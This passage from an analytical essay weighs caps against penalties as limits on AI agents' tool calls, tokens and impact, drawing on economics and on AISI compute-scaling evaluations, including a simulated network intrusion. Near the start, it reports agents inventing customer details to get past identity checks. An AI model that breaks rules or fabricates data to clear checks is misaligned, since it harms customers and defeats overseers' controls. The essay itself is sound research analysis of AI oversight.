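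Sah and colleagues also give reasons to be cautious about these results. Planning and checking multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8, whether or not the verifier rejected anything. The agents also broke a rule in most of the conversations they completed successfully, for example by inventing a customer's details to get past an identity check. If the verifier had caught every violation, success would have fallen much further. In most of the settings tested, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule.

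### Why developers might relax the limits

Someone could accept all these arguments and still think developers will keep their limits despite the higher cost. Those who expect developers to relax the limits point out that the cost of restraint is easier to see than the benefit.

Suppose a limit makes an agent fail 5% of its tasks, each worth $1,000, but prevents an accident that would happen once in 100,000 tasks and cause $10 million of damage. The limit is worth keeping, because it costs an average of $50 per task and prevents an average of $100 in damage. But if the developer removes the limit for a trial of 1,000 tasks, it will probably see about 50 more successes and has a 99% chance of seeing no accidents, which would make the limit look like a waste of money. The developer would need to run about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one accident.

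Long tasks can also make a limit less useful while making it more burdensome. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an experiment that replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it offers automated approval as the alternative, but it is plausible that people become less attentive after approving dozens of harmless commands.

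Competition adds to the pressure, because customers may switch to a rival whose agent finishes more of their tasks. *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* notes that this pressure is weaker for a laboratory that uses an agent for its own alignment research, since that agent isn't competing directly in a market. Catalini and colleagues add that a company may gain from deploying unchecked agents while other people bear much of the risk.

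Companies won't necessarily choose too little restraint. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who divide their spending between AI capacity and verification, which discourages agents from pursuing a measured score at the expense of useful work. In this model, if companies share no common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would raise welfare. With a common risk, more verification also makes losses less likely and encourages useful work, though an effect on wages may outweigh these gains. Even then, society would benefit if companies moved some of their spending from capacity to verification. The case for expecting too little restraint is therefore strongest where an accident would harm people outside the company.

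Developers might also avoid most of the cost of restraint by limiting its expensive forms to the most dangerous tasks. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes reserving costly, specialised agents for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk. If such an agent needs three times the usual computation and handles 1% of tasks, all of equal size, total computation rises by only 2%. However, developers would have to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance. The cost would also rise if those tasks became more common, as they probably will if people give better agents more consequential work. If they made up 20% of tasks, total computation would rise by 40%.

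## How caps and penalties respond to longer and more valuable tasks

A developer who wants an agent to make fewer tool calls can either cap the calls or charge for them. A cap and a penalty may have the same effect on this year's tasks but very different effects on next year's, if those are longer or worth more. Under a cap of B, the agent chooses its plan to

maximise value, subject to means ≤ B.

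Under a penalty of λ per unit, it chooses its plan to

maximise value − λ × means.

### One task under both limits

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for success, succeeds 90% of the time, and receives a penalty of 0.001 for each tool call. Its average score is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 on a task that takes 50 calls and 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 on a task that takes 2,000, so it does better to skip the long task. If the reward for the long task is 40, its average score becomes 36 − 2 = 34, and it attempts the task. A cap of 500 calls blocks the long task whether the reward is 1 or 40.

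Neither limit stops a better agent that needs only 400 calls for the same task. The table shows how much completed work the customer loses on average in each case. The penalty only lowers the agent's reward, so the customer loses nothing if the agent goes ahead.

| Task | Agent's reward after the penalty | Value lost to the penalty | Value lost to the 500-call cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 calls, worth 1 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
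| 2,000 calls, worth 1 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 calls, worth 40 | 34 | 0 | 36 |
| 400 calls, worth 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 calls, worth 40 | 35.6 | 0 | 0 |

Both outcomes have rough counterparts in training. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a model given strong tool penalties early in training may learn to avoid tools altogether instead of learning when they help. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a length penalty shortened the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model much more than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The paper attributes this to the training problems, which were simple arithmetic exercises so easy for the larger model that it could do without 90% of its reasoning.

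In the example, the agent goes ahead whenever 0.9 × value is more than 0.001 × calls. The penalty works like a cap of 900 calls on a task worth 1 and 36,000 calls on a task worth 40. If tasks get longer but are still worth 1, the agent stops attempting them once they need 900 calls or more. If value grows in proportion to length, the penalty stays a constant share of 0.9 × value. For example, it is 5.6% for both a 50-call task worth 1 and a 2,000-call task worth 40.

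Even then, the penalty discourages waste less on more valuable tasks. Ten extra calls incur a penalty of 0.01. On a task worth 1, they are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 1 percentage point. On a task worth 40, they are worthwhile if they raise it by more than 0.025 points, so the agent has a reason to make almost any check that might help. A developer who introduced the penalty to limit waste would have to increase it as tasks become more valuable.

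A cap doesn't weaken in this way, but its shadow price, the value gained by raising it by one call, rises with the value of the tasks. Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks whose lengths are spread evenly up to 2,000 calls. A cap of 500 calls per task blocks 750 of them. Raising the cap by one call lets through half a task more on average, which adds 0.45 in value if each task is worth 1 and 18 if each is worth 40.

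Longer tasks alone can have the opposite effect on the shadow price. If task lengths are instead spread up to 4,000 calls, the cap blocks 875 tasks, but raising it by one call lets through only a quarter of a task on average. A developer who tests the cap by raising it slightly could conclude that it matters less than before, even though it is blocking more work.

### Prices and quantities

Pollution regulators face a similar choice. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Weitzman asked whether a regulator should set an emission standard or charge a tax. If the regulator knows all the costs and benefits, the choice makes no difference, because a tax can normally achieve the same result as any standard. The choice matters when the regulator is unsure what it would cost firms to pollute less. A developer who sets one limit for many tasks, without knowing how much each task needs, is in a similar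 position.

Weitzman derived a formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity. Applied to an agent's tool calls, it becomes

advantage of the penalty = σ² × (c − h) ÷ (2 × c²).

Here c is how fast the value of an extra call falls as the agent makes more calls, h is how fast the harm from an extra call rises, and σ² is the variance of the developer's error about what a call is worth. The penalty is better if c is larger than h, and the cap is better if h is larger.

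For example, suppose the first call is worth 10 cents and each later call is worth 0.01 cents less than the one before. Each call also does 5 cents of harm, which could be the price of the computation. The best number of calls is then 500. But suppose every call is worth 2 cents more on half the tasks and 2 cents less on the other half, and the developer can't tell which tasks are which. With a penalty of 5 cents per call, the agent makes 700 calls on the more valuable tasks and 300 on the others, which is the best number for each. With a cap of 500 and no penalty, it makes 500 calls on every task, which loses $2 of net value per task.

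Now suppose the first 250 calls do no harm, and each call after that does 0.02 cents more harm than the one before, so the 500th still does 5 cents of harm. The best numbers of calls become about 567 and 433. The cap is off by 67 calls and the penalty by 133, so the cap does better by $2 per task.

The difference becomes much larger if the stakes rise and nobody changes the limit. Suppose every call becomes worth 10 cents more, and leave aside the 2-cent uncertainty. The penalty now leads the agent to make 1,500 calls. If each call still does 5 cents of harm, that is the best number, and the 500-call cap wastes $50 per task. If each call does more harm than the last, the best number is about 833. The penalty then costs about $67 per task because the agent makes too many calls, while the cap costs about $17 because it makes too few.

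A penalty therefore suits means whose harm is proportional to how much the agent uses them. Tokens bought at a fixed price are the clearest case, since the developer can charge the agent that price. Newell and Pizer applied Weitzman's reasoning to greenhouse gases in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* and found that a price brings several times the expected net benefits of a quantity limit. The damage from these gases depends on the total that has built up, so one year's emissions barely change the harm from an extra tonne.

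A cap is better where harm rises suddenly. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price for each flight would be more efficient, but too few planes might turn up, so it is better to order the number required. Weitzman suspects that planners will often prefer to set quantities because a badly chosen price can lead to much worse mistakes. A cap is probably also better for an agent that could do irreversible damage, as long as the developer knows roughly where the danger starts.

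The choice between a cap and a penalty matters more when tasks vary more. If the uncertainty in the first example doubles from 2 cents to 4, the penalty's advantage grows from $2 per task to $8. Agents that can do many kinds of work will probably face more varied tasks, so a developer who picks the wrong form of limit will lose more.

### The order in which plans become best

Turner has compared the same two forms as limits on an agent's impact on its surroundings. With an allowance R, a cap requires impact ≤ R, and a penalty subtracts impact ÷ R from the value of a plan. So 1/R serves as λ, and raising R loosens either limit.

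Turner illustrates the difference with odd jobs, using hours in place of impact. Mowing a lawn takes one hour and pays $20, tending a garden takes one hour and pays $15, and a newspaper route takes four hours and pays $45. The garden is never the best choice, because mowing pays more for the same time. With a cap on hours, mowing is best until the cap reaches four hours, when the newspaper route becomes best.

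With a charge for time, the newspaper route is a better choice than mowing the lawn only if an hour costs less than $8.33. This threshold is below the route's average pay of $11.25 an hour because anyone who takes the route gives up the lawn, so the three additional hours bring in only $25. At a charge of $10 an hour, mowing nets $10 and the route nets $5. At $8 an hour, mowing nets $12 and the route nets $13.

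The same rule applies to impact. As R rises, a more drastic plan replaces a milder one when

R > extra impact ÷ extra value.

The agent first takes the steps that bring the most value per unit of impact, so each later step brings less. Raising the rewards has the same effect as loosening the penalty. If all the jobs paid double, the newspaper route would become the best choice at any charge below $16.67 an hour, but the cap would still allow it only at four hours.

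Every plan that is best under some penalty is also best under some cap, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose a fourth job pays $25 for two hours. It is the best choice under a two-hour cap but not under any hourly charge, because mowing is better if an hour costs more than $8.33 and the newspaper route is better if it costs less. Weitzman mentions such exceptions in a footnote, and *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple decision problem in which no weighting of the rewards produces the best behaviour.

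This gap makes it harder to relax a limit gradually and watch for trouble. As the charge falls, a worker goes straight from one hour to four. An agent could likewise jump from a mild plan to a drastic one as its impact penalty falls, whereas a cap could hold it at an intermediate level.

### How much room a better agent leaves

Turner suggests starting with a very small R and raising it until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if useful plans become best well before catastrophic ones. Turner calls the plans α-buffered if R could grow by a factor of 1 + α between the point where a satisfactory plan is sure to have appeared and the earliest point where a catastrophic one could. If value runs from 0 to 1, a penalty is sure to leave this buffer when

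impact ratio × value range ≥ 1 + α.

The impact ratio is the impact of the mildest catastrophe divided by that of the most drastic satisfactory plan, and the value range is the difference in value between the best and worst satisfactory plans. With an impact ratio of 10 and a value range of 0.3, their product is 3, which guarantees a 2-buffer. If a better agent finds a catastrophic plan with only four times the impact of the most drastic satisfactory plan, the product falls to 1.2 and the guaranteed buffer to 0.2. At the same value range, the criterion guarantees no buffer when the impact ratio is below about 3.3.

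Turner also has a sharper criterion, which takes account of how good the agent's plan already is when a catastrophic plan replaces it. If the worst satisfactory plan has a value of 0.4, the tenfold gap gives a buffer of 3.5 and the fourfold gap gives 0.5. (Turner states the first of these as 4.5, but the formula gives 4.5 for 1 + α.)

With a smaller buffer, the developer has to raise R more slowly. A 2-buffer lets the developer triple R at each trial without skipping the safe range, so raising it a hundredfold takes five trials. With a 0.2-buffer, the developer can raise R by only 20% at a time, and the same increase takes 26 trials. The starting value of R also has to be low enough. Turner suggests measuring R in units of some trivial impact, such as making one paperclip, because R = 1 on an arbitrary scale may already be dangerous.

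Better agents may not have smaller buffers. An agent that considers more plans may find a catastrophic plan with less measured impact, but it may also find a lower-impact way to do the task. If both impacts halve, the ratio between them stays the same. The buffer shrinks only if the agent's ability to find harmful plans with low measured impact improves faster than its ability to find useful ones with low impact. This could happen if the impact measure misses some kinds of harm, since a strong search for high-value plans would tend to find plans that cause those harms.

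Rising stakes are a clearer problem for the penalty. A reader objected to Turner that an agent would choose a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a value of 10^1000 despite the penalty, and that a cap would be safer. Turner replied that value cannot exceed 1. But fixing value between 0 and 1 amounts to fixing the reward per task, and that reward changes when agents take on more valuable work.

Suppose the satisfactory plan has an impact of 1 and the catastrophe an impact of 10. With a value range of 0.3, the satisfactory plan appears by R = 3.3 and the catastrophe no earlier than R = 10, so a developer might choose R = 5. If every plan then becomes worth 40 times as much, the catastrophe could appear at R as low as 0.25, and the developer would have to cut R fortyfold to restore the old margin. A cap on impact at 5 would still exclude the catastrophe, however valuable it became. But neither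 limit would reliably stop a better agent that found a catastrophe with an impact of 4.

### Limits that adjust to the task

Since a fixed limit suits only some tasks, researchers have tried limits that change with the task. The simplest approach gives longer tasks a larger budget. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), which trains models to use tools, sets the budget at one and a half times the number of calls in a reference solution, so a task that needs four calls gets six before any penalty applies. The 2,000-call task would get 3,000, and the agent would have no reason to refuse it. But the developer needs to know in advance how many calls the task requires, which is easy for a training exercise but hard for work nobody has done before.

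Other methods penalize each token less on difficult tasks. Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, had a small model attempt each mathematics problem several times, and multiplied the penalty per token by the share of attempts that succeeded. After training, the model used over five times as many tokens on hard problems as on easy ones, up from 2.4 times. Its total token use fell by about half without a significant loss of accuracy.

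In *Apriel-Reasoner*, the cleanest comparison with a fixed penalty, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 15-billion-parameter model that differed only in how the length penalty worked. With the fixed penalty, the model solved 71.7% of problems from the 2025 AIME competition, slightly below its 73.3% before training. With a penalty that shrank on harder problems, it solved 78.3% and used only 2% more tokens than with the fixed penalty. On the hardest group of problems, accuracy rose from 10% to 22%. The test covers only 30 problems and one model, but the results suggest that some of the accuracy lost to restraint comes from applying the same penalty to every problem.

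A penalty based on the success rate rises as a model gets better at a problem, so the limit tightens without anyone changing it. This is useful if a better agent needs fewer resources, but a task can be long without being difficult. An agent that succeeds at the 2,000-call task 90% of the time would incur 90% of the full penalty, or 1.8, so it would still do best to refuse the task if it were worth 1.

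Developers can also limit average use and let the agent divide it among tasks. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average number of tokens per answer, and *Leash* (2025) raises the penalty when answers average more than the target length and lowers it when they average less. Both follow a standard method that *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes, in which λ rises slowly until the agent meets the constraint. An average limit of 500 calls per task would let an agent do both the 50-call and the 2,000-call tasks, provided that no more than about 23% of the tasks were the longer kind.

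With a limit on the average, the developer gives up control over any single task. If 99 tasks take 50 calls each, the hundredth can take 45,050 and the average will still be 500. Methods of this kind can also break the constraint during training, while they are still adjusting λ, as *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) points out. And if the agent cannot meet the target, the penalty may never settle. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave a simulated agent the impossible instruction never to touch the ground. The penalty kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed, although rescaling the penalties prevented this. The same problem could arise if tasks become too long to meet a fixed average.

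*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead looks for the smallest token budget at which the model still reaches a chosen level of performance. That budget shrinks as the model improves, so the developer uses fewer tokens. But the developer gives up any performance above the chosen level and no longer has a fixed limit on tokens, since harder tasks would need a larger budget to reach it.

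According to Weitzman, the ideal limit would set the allowance in advance for every circumstance. He considers this infeasible because the rule would be expensive to write and hard to understand, and often only the producer knows the true cost. An agent may likewise have better information than its developer about how many calls a task needs. Giving it a larger allowance for harder tasks would create an incentive to make tasks look hard.

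A fixed cap around an adjustable penalty removes part of this problem. Pardinas and colleagues always gave the full penalty to an answer that reached the maximum length unfinished, however hard the problem. But the cap has to be high enough for the longest legitimate task. If it were 2,000 calls and the penalty failed, an agent could waste 1,950 calls on a booking that needed only 50. The developer would also have to raise the cap when the first 4,000-call task arrived.

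## Whether more capable agents gain more from extra compute

How much an agent loses under a limit depends on what it would have done with more resources. Capability and resources are substitutes if a more capable agent gains less from extra resources than a weaker one does, and complements if it gains more. A researcher can test which they are by giving a weaker and a stronger agent the same tasks, once with a small budget and once with a large one. The numbers in the table are invented.

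| Tasks completed out of 100 | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 20 | 40 |
| Stronger agent, if capability and means are substitutes | 60 | 70 |
| Stronger agent, if capability and means are complements | 45 | 85 |

The weaker agent completes 20 fewer tasks when held to the small budget. If the loss from restraint shrinks as agents become more capable, the stronger agent should lose fewer tasks than that, such as the 10 in the middle row. If the loss grows, the stronger agent should lose more, such as the 40 in the bottom row. In percentage terms, though, the stronger agent in the bottom row loses slightly less than the weaker one (47% against 50%).

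The choice of tasks also matters. On a fixed set of tasks, the loss from a compute cap can rise at first as agents become more capable, because an agent too weak for any of the tasks gains nothing from a larger budget. The loss eventually shrinks as agents approach a perfect score.

### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

The most direct evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They ran six on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, one covering ten models and the other five. The token limit for each attempt ranged from 5 million to 100 million, depending on the benchmark. The agent summarised its history when its context window filled up,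 and it could keep thinking after submitting an answer and submit another.

The table gives the average gain from the upper end of the usual budget to the budget that McFadyen and colleagues allowed.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
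| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because other testers already allow large budgets there. On HealthBench, however, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference.

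These averages don't show whether better models lose more performance under a small budget. To test this, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model gained from a tenfold increase in tokens, between the point where it began to solve tasks and the point where its performance levelled off. They then correlated this gain with the model's release date, on a scale from −1 (the newer model gained less in every pair of models) to +1 (the newer model gained more in every pair).

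On capture-the-flag cybersecurity puzzles, the correlation between a model's release date and its gain from extra compute was 0.94 across ten models, which is strong evidence for complements. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the correlation was 0.60, meaning the newer model gained more in 12 of the 15 possible pairs. With only six models, a correlation at least that high would occur about 7% of the time even if release date made no difference. On SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the newer model gained more in 9, 8 and 7 of the 15 pairs, which is about what chance would produce.

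AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. An agent giving medical advice can't check its work this way. McFadyen and colleagues add that the medical benchmark HealthBench may mostly test knowledge, or that their automatic grader may not detect improvements.

Even on HealthBench, allowing models to resubmit raised the share of answers above a pass mark by about 14 percentage points, mostly within three submissions. Part of this gain is artificial, because McFadyen and colleagues counted each model's best submission, and the models often later replaced a good answer with a worse one.

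### Familiar tasks and new ones

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally used fewer tokens on tasks that every model could solve. Their estimates imply that the newest model needed about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest on the capture-the-flag tasks, 39% fewer on TerminalBench, 37% fewer on HealthBench and 22% fewer on SWE-Bench Pro. They found no clear saving on Humanity's Last Exam, and FrontierMath had too few such tasks to tell.

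Newer models could also solve tasks that older ones couldn't. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance of reliably solving a task of average difficulty rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 25 on TerminalBench. On all three, the improvement was largest on the harder tasks.

Capability and compute therefore look like substitutes on tasks that both agents can solve, and like complements on tasks that only the better one can. Suppose an older agent can solve ten easy tasks using 6 million tokens each. A newer agent needs only 4 million for each of these, and it can also solve ten hard tasks using 20 million each. With a cap of 5 million tokens per task, the older agent can no longer solve any of the easy tasks. The newer agent loses nothing if people assign only the easy tasks, but it loses ten tasks if they assign the hard ones as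 well. If there were 20 hard tasks, it would lose twice as many tasks as the older agent.

The saving on familiar tasks isn't universal. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

The effect of a limit also depends on its form. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a whole budget on one long attempt with dividing it among ten short ones. They counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Dividing the budget helped newer models less than older ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. As models improve, then, allowing only one attempt seems to reduce performance less for a given total budget, while keeping every attempt short seems to reduce it more.

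### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

AISI has also built a simulated company network, called *The Last Ones*, in which an agent must complete 32 steps to break in and steal protected data. AISI first estimated that this would take a human expert 14 hours, and later raised the estimate to 20. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network, and found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%. The 100-million-token figure for Opus 4.6 comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

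| Average steps completed out of 32 | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 | 16 |

Opus 4.6 gains about six steps from the larger budget. To gain as many, GPT-4o would have to complete nearly eight steps, more than four times its result at 10 million tokens. If it gained 59%, the largest gain of any tested model, it would add only one step. So the number of steps lost to the smaller budget is almost certainly higher for Opus 4.6 than for GPT-4o. The percentage lost might not be higher, since nobody knows what percentage GPT-4o would gain.

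The range also shows why the trend may not last on a fixed task. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps with up to 100 million tokens and completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts. AISI found that it was still improving at that token limit. McFadyen and colleagues tested a later version of the same model, and its progress levelled off after it had completed most of the steps. The weakest model in their comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also levelled off, but probably because the remaining steps were too hard for it.

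### Time horizons under two budgets

A time horizon avoids some of this difficulty because it has no maximum score. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs. AISI estimated 80% time horizons on cybersecurity tasks with budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task.

| | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens | Absolute loss | Ratio | Relative loss |
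|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model | 40 minutes | 4 hours | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 | 83% |
| The frontier in AISI's analysis | 2 hours | 14 hours | 12 hours | 7 | 86% |

The loss from the smaller budget nearly quadruples when measured in hours, but barely changes in relative terms. Recovering the loss takes the same relative increase in compute in both cases, 20 times as many tokens.

Another AISI result suggests the relative loss is growing faster than this. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in the frontier's horizon is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The figures in the table imply a smaller difference. Between the two rows, the horizon at the small budget triples. With a 60% steeper trend, the horizon at the large budget would rise by a factor of 3^1.6, or about 5.8, from 4 hours to 23. It rises only to 14 hours, which corresponds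 to a trend about 14% steeper.

This makes the growth in relative loss much less certain than the growth in absolute loss. It isn't a contradiction, though, because AISI rounds the horizons heavily and a single model can lie off the trend.

### How many tokens a long task needs

Fixed budgets affect long tasks first, because long tasks take more tokens. AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to complete it. The comparison covers 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. The relation is roughly

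tokens needed = k × (human time)^β,

where k is a constant and β lies between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needs between five and ten times as many tokens.

If this minimum were fixed, a cap of B tokens would rule out every task longer than (B/k)^(1/β), however skilled the agent. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would make the longest possible task 20 times as long if β is 1, and about 72 times as long if β is 0.7.

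The horizons in the table grew only six- or sevenfold, so today's agents fail many of the longer tasks even when they have enough tokens. As their skill improves, the ratio should rise from 7 towards 20 or more if the minimum stays the same. If newer agents do the same work with far fewer tokens, the ratio could fall instead.

There are several reasons not to rely on this relation too much:

- AISI has tested it only on cybersecurity and software, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.
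- Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, and AISI itself expects that the minimum may move as models improve.
- More agents succeed at short tasks, so the cheapest success on a short task is more likely to be a lucky one. This would make long tasks look relatively more expensive than they are.
- Tasks that needed more tokens than any tester allowed don't appear in the data at all, which would have the opposite effect.

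AISI's illustration is also hard to reconcile with the fitted numbers. In it, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. Even if β is 1, a 40-hour week needs only 40 times as many tokens as an hour, so 5 million tokens for an hour would become 200 million for a week. AISI had not yet published the full analysis.

### When the best agent also uses the least

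In some comparisons, greater capability seems to substitute for extra compute. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents 39 hacking challenges and limited the cost of each attempt. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of them with a limit of $0.80 and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% with the higher limit, and most of its successes cost no more than $0.80. It averaged about 21 tool calls per attempt, compared with 145 for DeepSeek.

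A tighter limit therefore reduced the weaker agent's performance more. This is partly because GPT-5.5 had nearly run out of challenges to solve, so the result is weak evidence about harder ones. A dollar limit also allows a model more tokens if its price per token is lower.

The budget mattered much less on defensive work. Kassianik and colleagues had agents answer 31 questions about recorded attacks by searching security logs. Doubling DeepSeek's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made nearly 500 more tool calls. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with about an eighth as many calls. The questions have been public for years, and some models could answer many of them without tools, so the best scores may partly reflect memorized answers.

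In a more recent example, *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), agents had three hours to turn each of 40 circuit designs into a physical layout. Among the general-purpose agents, GPT-6 Astra scored highest (0.75 out of 1) and used the fewest tokens (11.2 million per task) and tool calls (112). GLM-5.3 used about three times as many tokens and scored 0.48.

That looks like a clear case of skill replacing resources, but the pattern changes with circuit size. GPT-6 Astra used many more tool calls and much more time on larger circuits, and its scores fell only slightly. Several of the weaker agents had already used much of their time on small circuits, so they had little left for large ones, and their scores fell more. The three-hour limit therefore probably hurts the weaker agents more at present, though it would also restrict GPT-6 Astra on large enough circuits. *AnalogLayoutWorld* didn't vary the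 limit, so its results can't show how much either kind of agent would gain from more time.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that whether more capable agents gain more from extra compute depends on the kind of work. The study followed ten models through 71 long research and engineering tasks and measured the gains each made after the first 20% of its budget. On tasks that involved making computer systems run faster, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro had made 91 to 100% of these later gains by the time they had used 60% of the budget, while GLM 5.2 had made only 71.5%. If the budget had been cut by 40%, GLM 5.2 would have lost more than a quarter of its later gains, and the other three less than a tenth.

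On this kind of work, models with higher scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, tended to improve earlier. In a broader group of systems and software engineering tasks, models that were better at scientific reasoning were more likely to keep improving late. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar scores at first and then diverged, so a test with a small budget would have missed the difference. Each comparison is based on only four or five models.

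### Slowing returns

Even where more compute keeps helping, each extra token usually helps less than the one before. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular tested agents with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones had begun to level off, and agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled.

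As a result, raising a cap slightly can add little even when the total loss from the cap is large. For example, if an agent gains 10 percentage points from every tenfold increase in tokens, raising its cap from 49 million to 50 million tokens adds less than 0.1 points.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Slow Down* that returns slow further in very long sessions. They gave four agents 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a small space, with up to 100 million tokens per session. The problems are scored on different scales, so the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A 400-point difference means the stronger side wins ten times for every loss.

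Restarting from scratch provides a natural comparison. Suppose one batch contains ten independent attempts and another contains one. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the larger batch wins with odds of 10 to 1. In general,

Elo gain = 400 × log₁₀(attempts in the larger batch ÷ attempts in the smaller batch).

Making ten times as many attempts therefore always adds 400 points. At first, several agents gained more than this from making a session ten times as long. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than this in the combined results, so they would have done better to start a new attempt than to continue the session.

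One agent, Kimi Code, reached this point at 38 million tokens on a packing problem. Three sessions of about 33 million tokens each beat a single session of 100 million by 264 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten sessions of 10 million each by 355 points. A cap of around 35 million tokens per session would therefore have improved the result, as long as the agent could restart.

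There is no evidence in these results that larger models escape the slowdown. Liu and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3.5 and found curves of the same general shape. In seven programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, however, the top human contestants gained more from each doubling of their time than from the one before. An agent that learned from its own work in this way would lose a lot if a cap stopped it early. But the human figures may exaggerate the difference, because contestants who improve late are more likely to finish near the top and so to appear in the data.

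The slowdown also makes it possible to save compute with little loss in score. Zheng and colleagues designed a rule for deciding at regular intervals whether a run is worth continuing. When they applied it to recorded runs, it saved about a third of the running time and lost 2.4% of the score on one set of tasks and 3.3% on the other.

### Caps that the agent doesn't know about

All of these experiments measure the effect of a tester limiting an agent, not of training an agent to use less. In most cases, the agent had no reason to behave differently under the smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues let each attempt run up to the large budget and counted the task as solved at a smaller one if the agent had succeeded by then. Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell their agents about the spending limit.

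An agent that knows it has only 2.5 million tokens can choose a shorter plan or submit a rough answer before it runs out, so the losses measured so far are probably larger than those of an agent that has learned to work within its budget. Learning to do this might reduce losses most for better agents, if they are also better at changing their plans, but we can't assume so because Lin and colleagues found that stronger agents aren't reliably more aware of their budgets.

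A decisive experiment would use several generations of one model family. Researchers would train each generation to work within budgets of, say, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens, and tell it which budget applied. The tasks would have to range from minutes to weeks of human work, so that the oldest model could solve some and the newest couldn't solve them all.

The researchers would then compare the generations on two sets of tasks: tasks that every generation can solve with the largest budget, and tasks that get longer as the models improve. If smaller budgets reduced newer models' performance less on both sets, capability and compute would be substitutes, and token caps would limit agents less as they became more capable. If smaller budgets reduced it more on both sets, capability and compute would be complements. AISI's results make a mixed outcome more likely, with newer models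 losing less performance on the shared tasks and more on the longer ones. In that case, the performance lost to a token cap would depend mainly on how quickly people give agents longer work.

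## Whether efficiency keeps up with longer tasks

A token cap gets looser as agents learn to do the same work with fewer tokens, and tighter as people give them longer work. Which effect is stronger depends on how fast each one moves. For the longest tasks an agent can do,

tokens needed = k × (task length)^β ÷ efficiency,

where task length is the time a skilled human needs and β lies between 0.7 and 1.0, as in AISI's comparison of human time with tokens. Efficiency is how many times fewer tokens an agent needs than an earlier agent needed for the same task. If efficiency grows faster than (task length)^β, a fixed cap becomes less restrictive even for the hardest work.

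### How much more the longest tasks need each year

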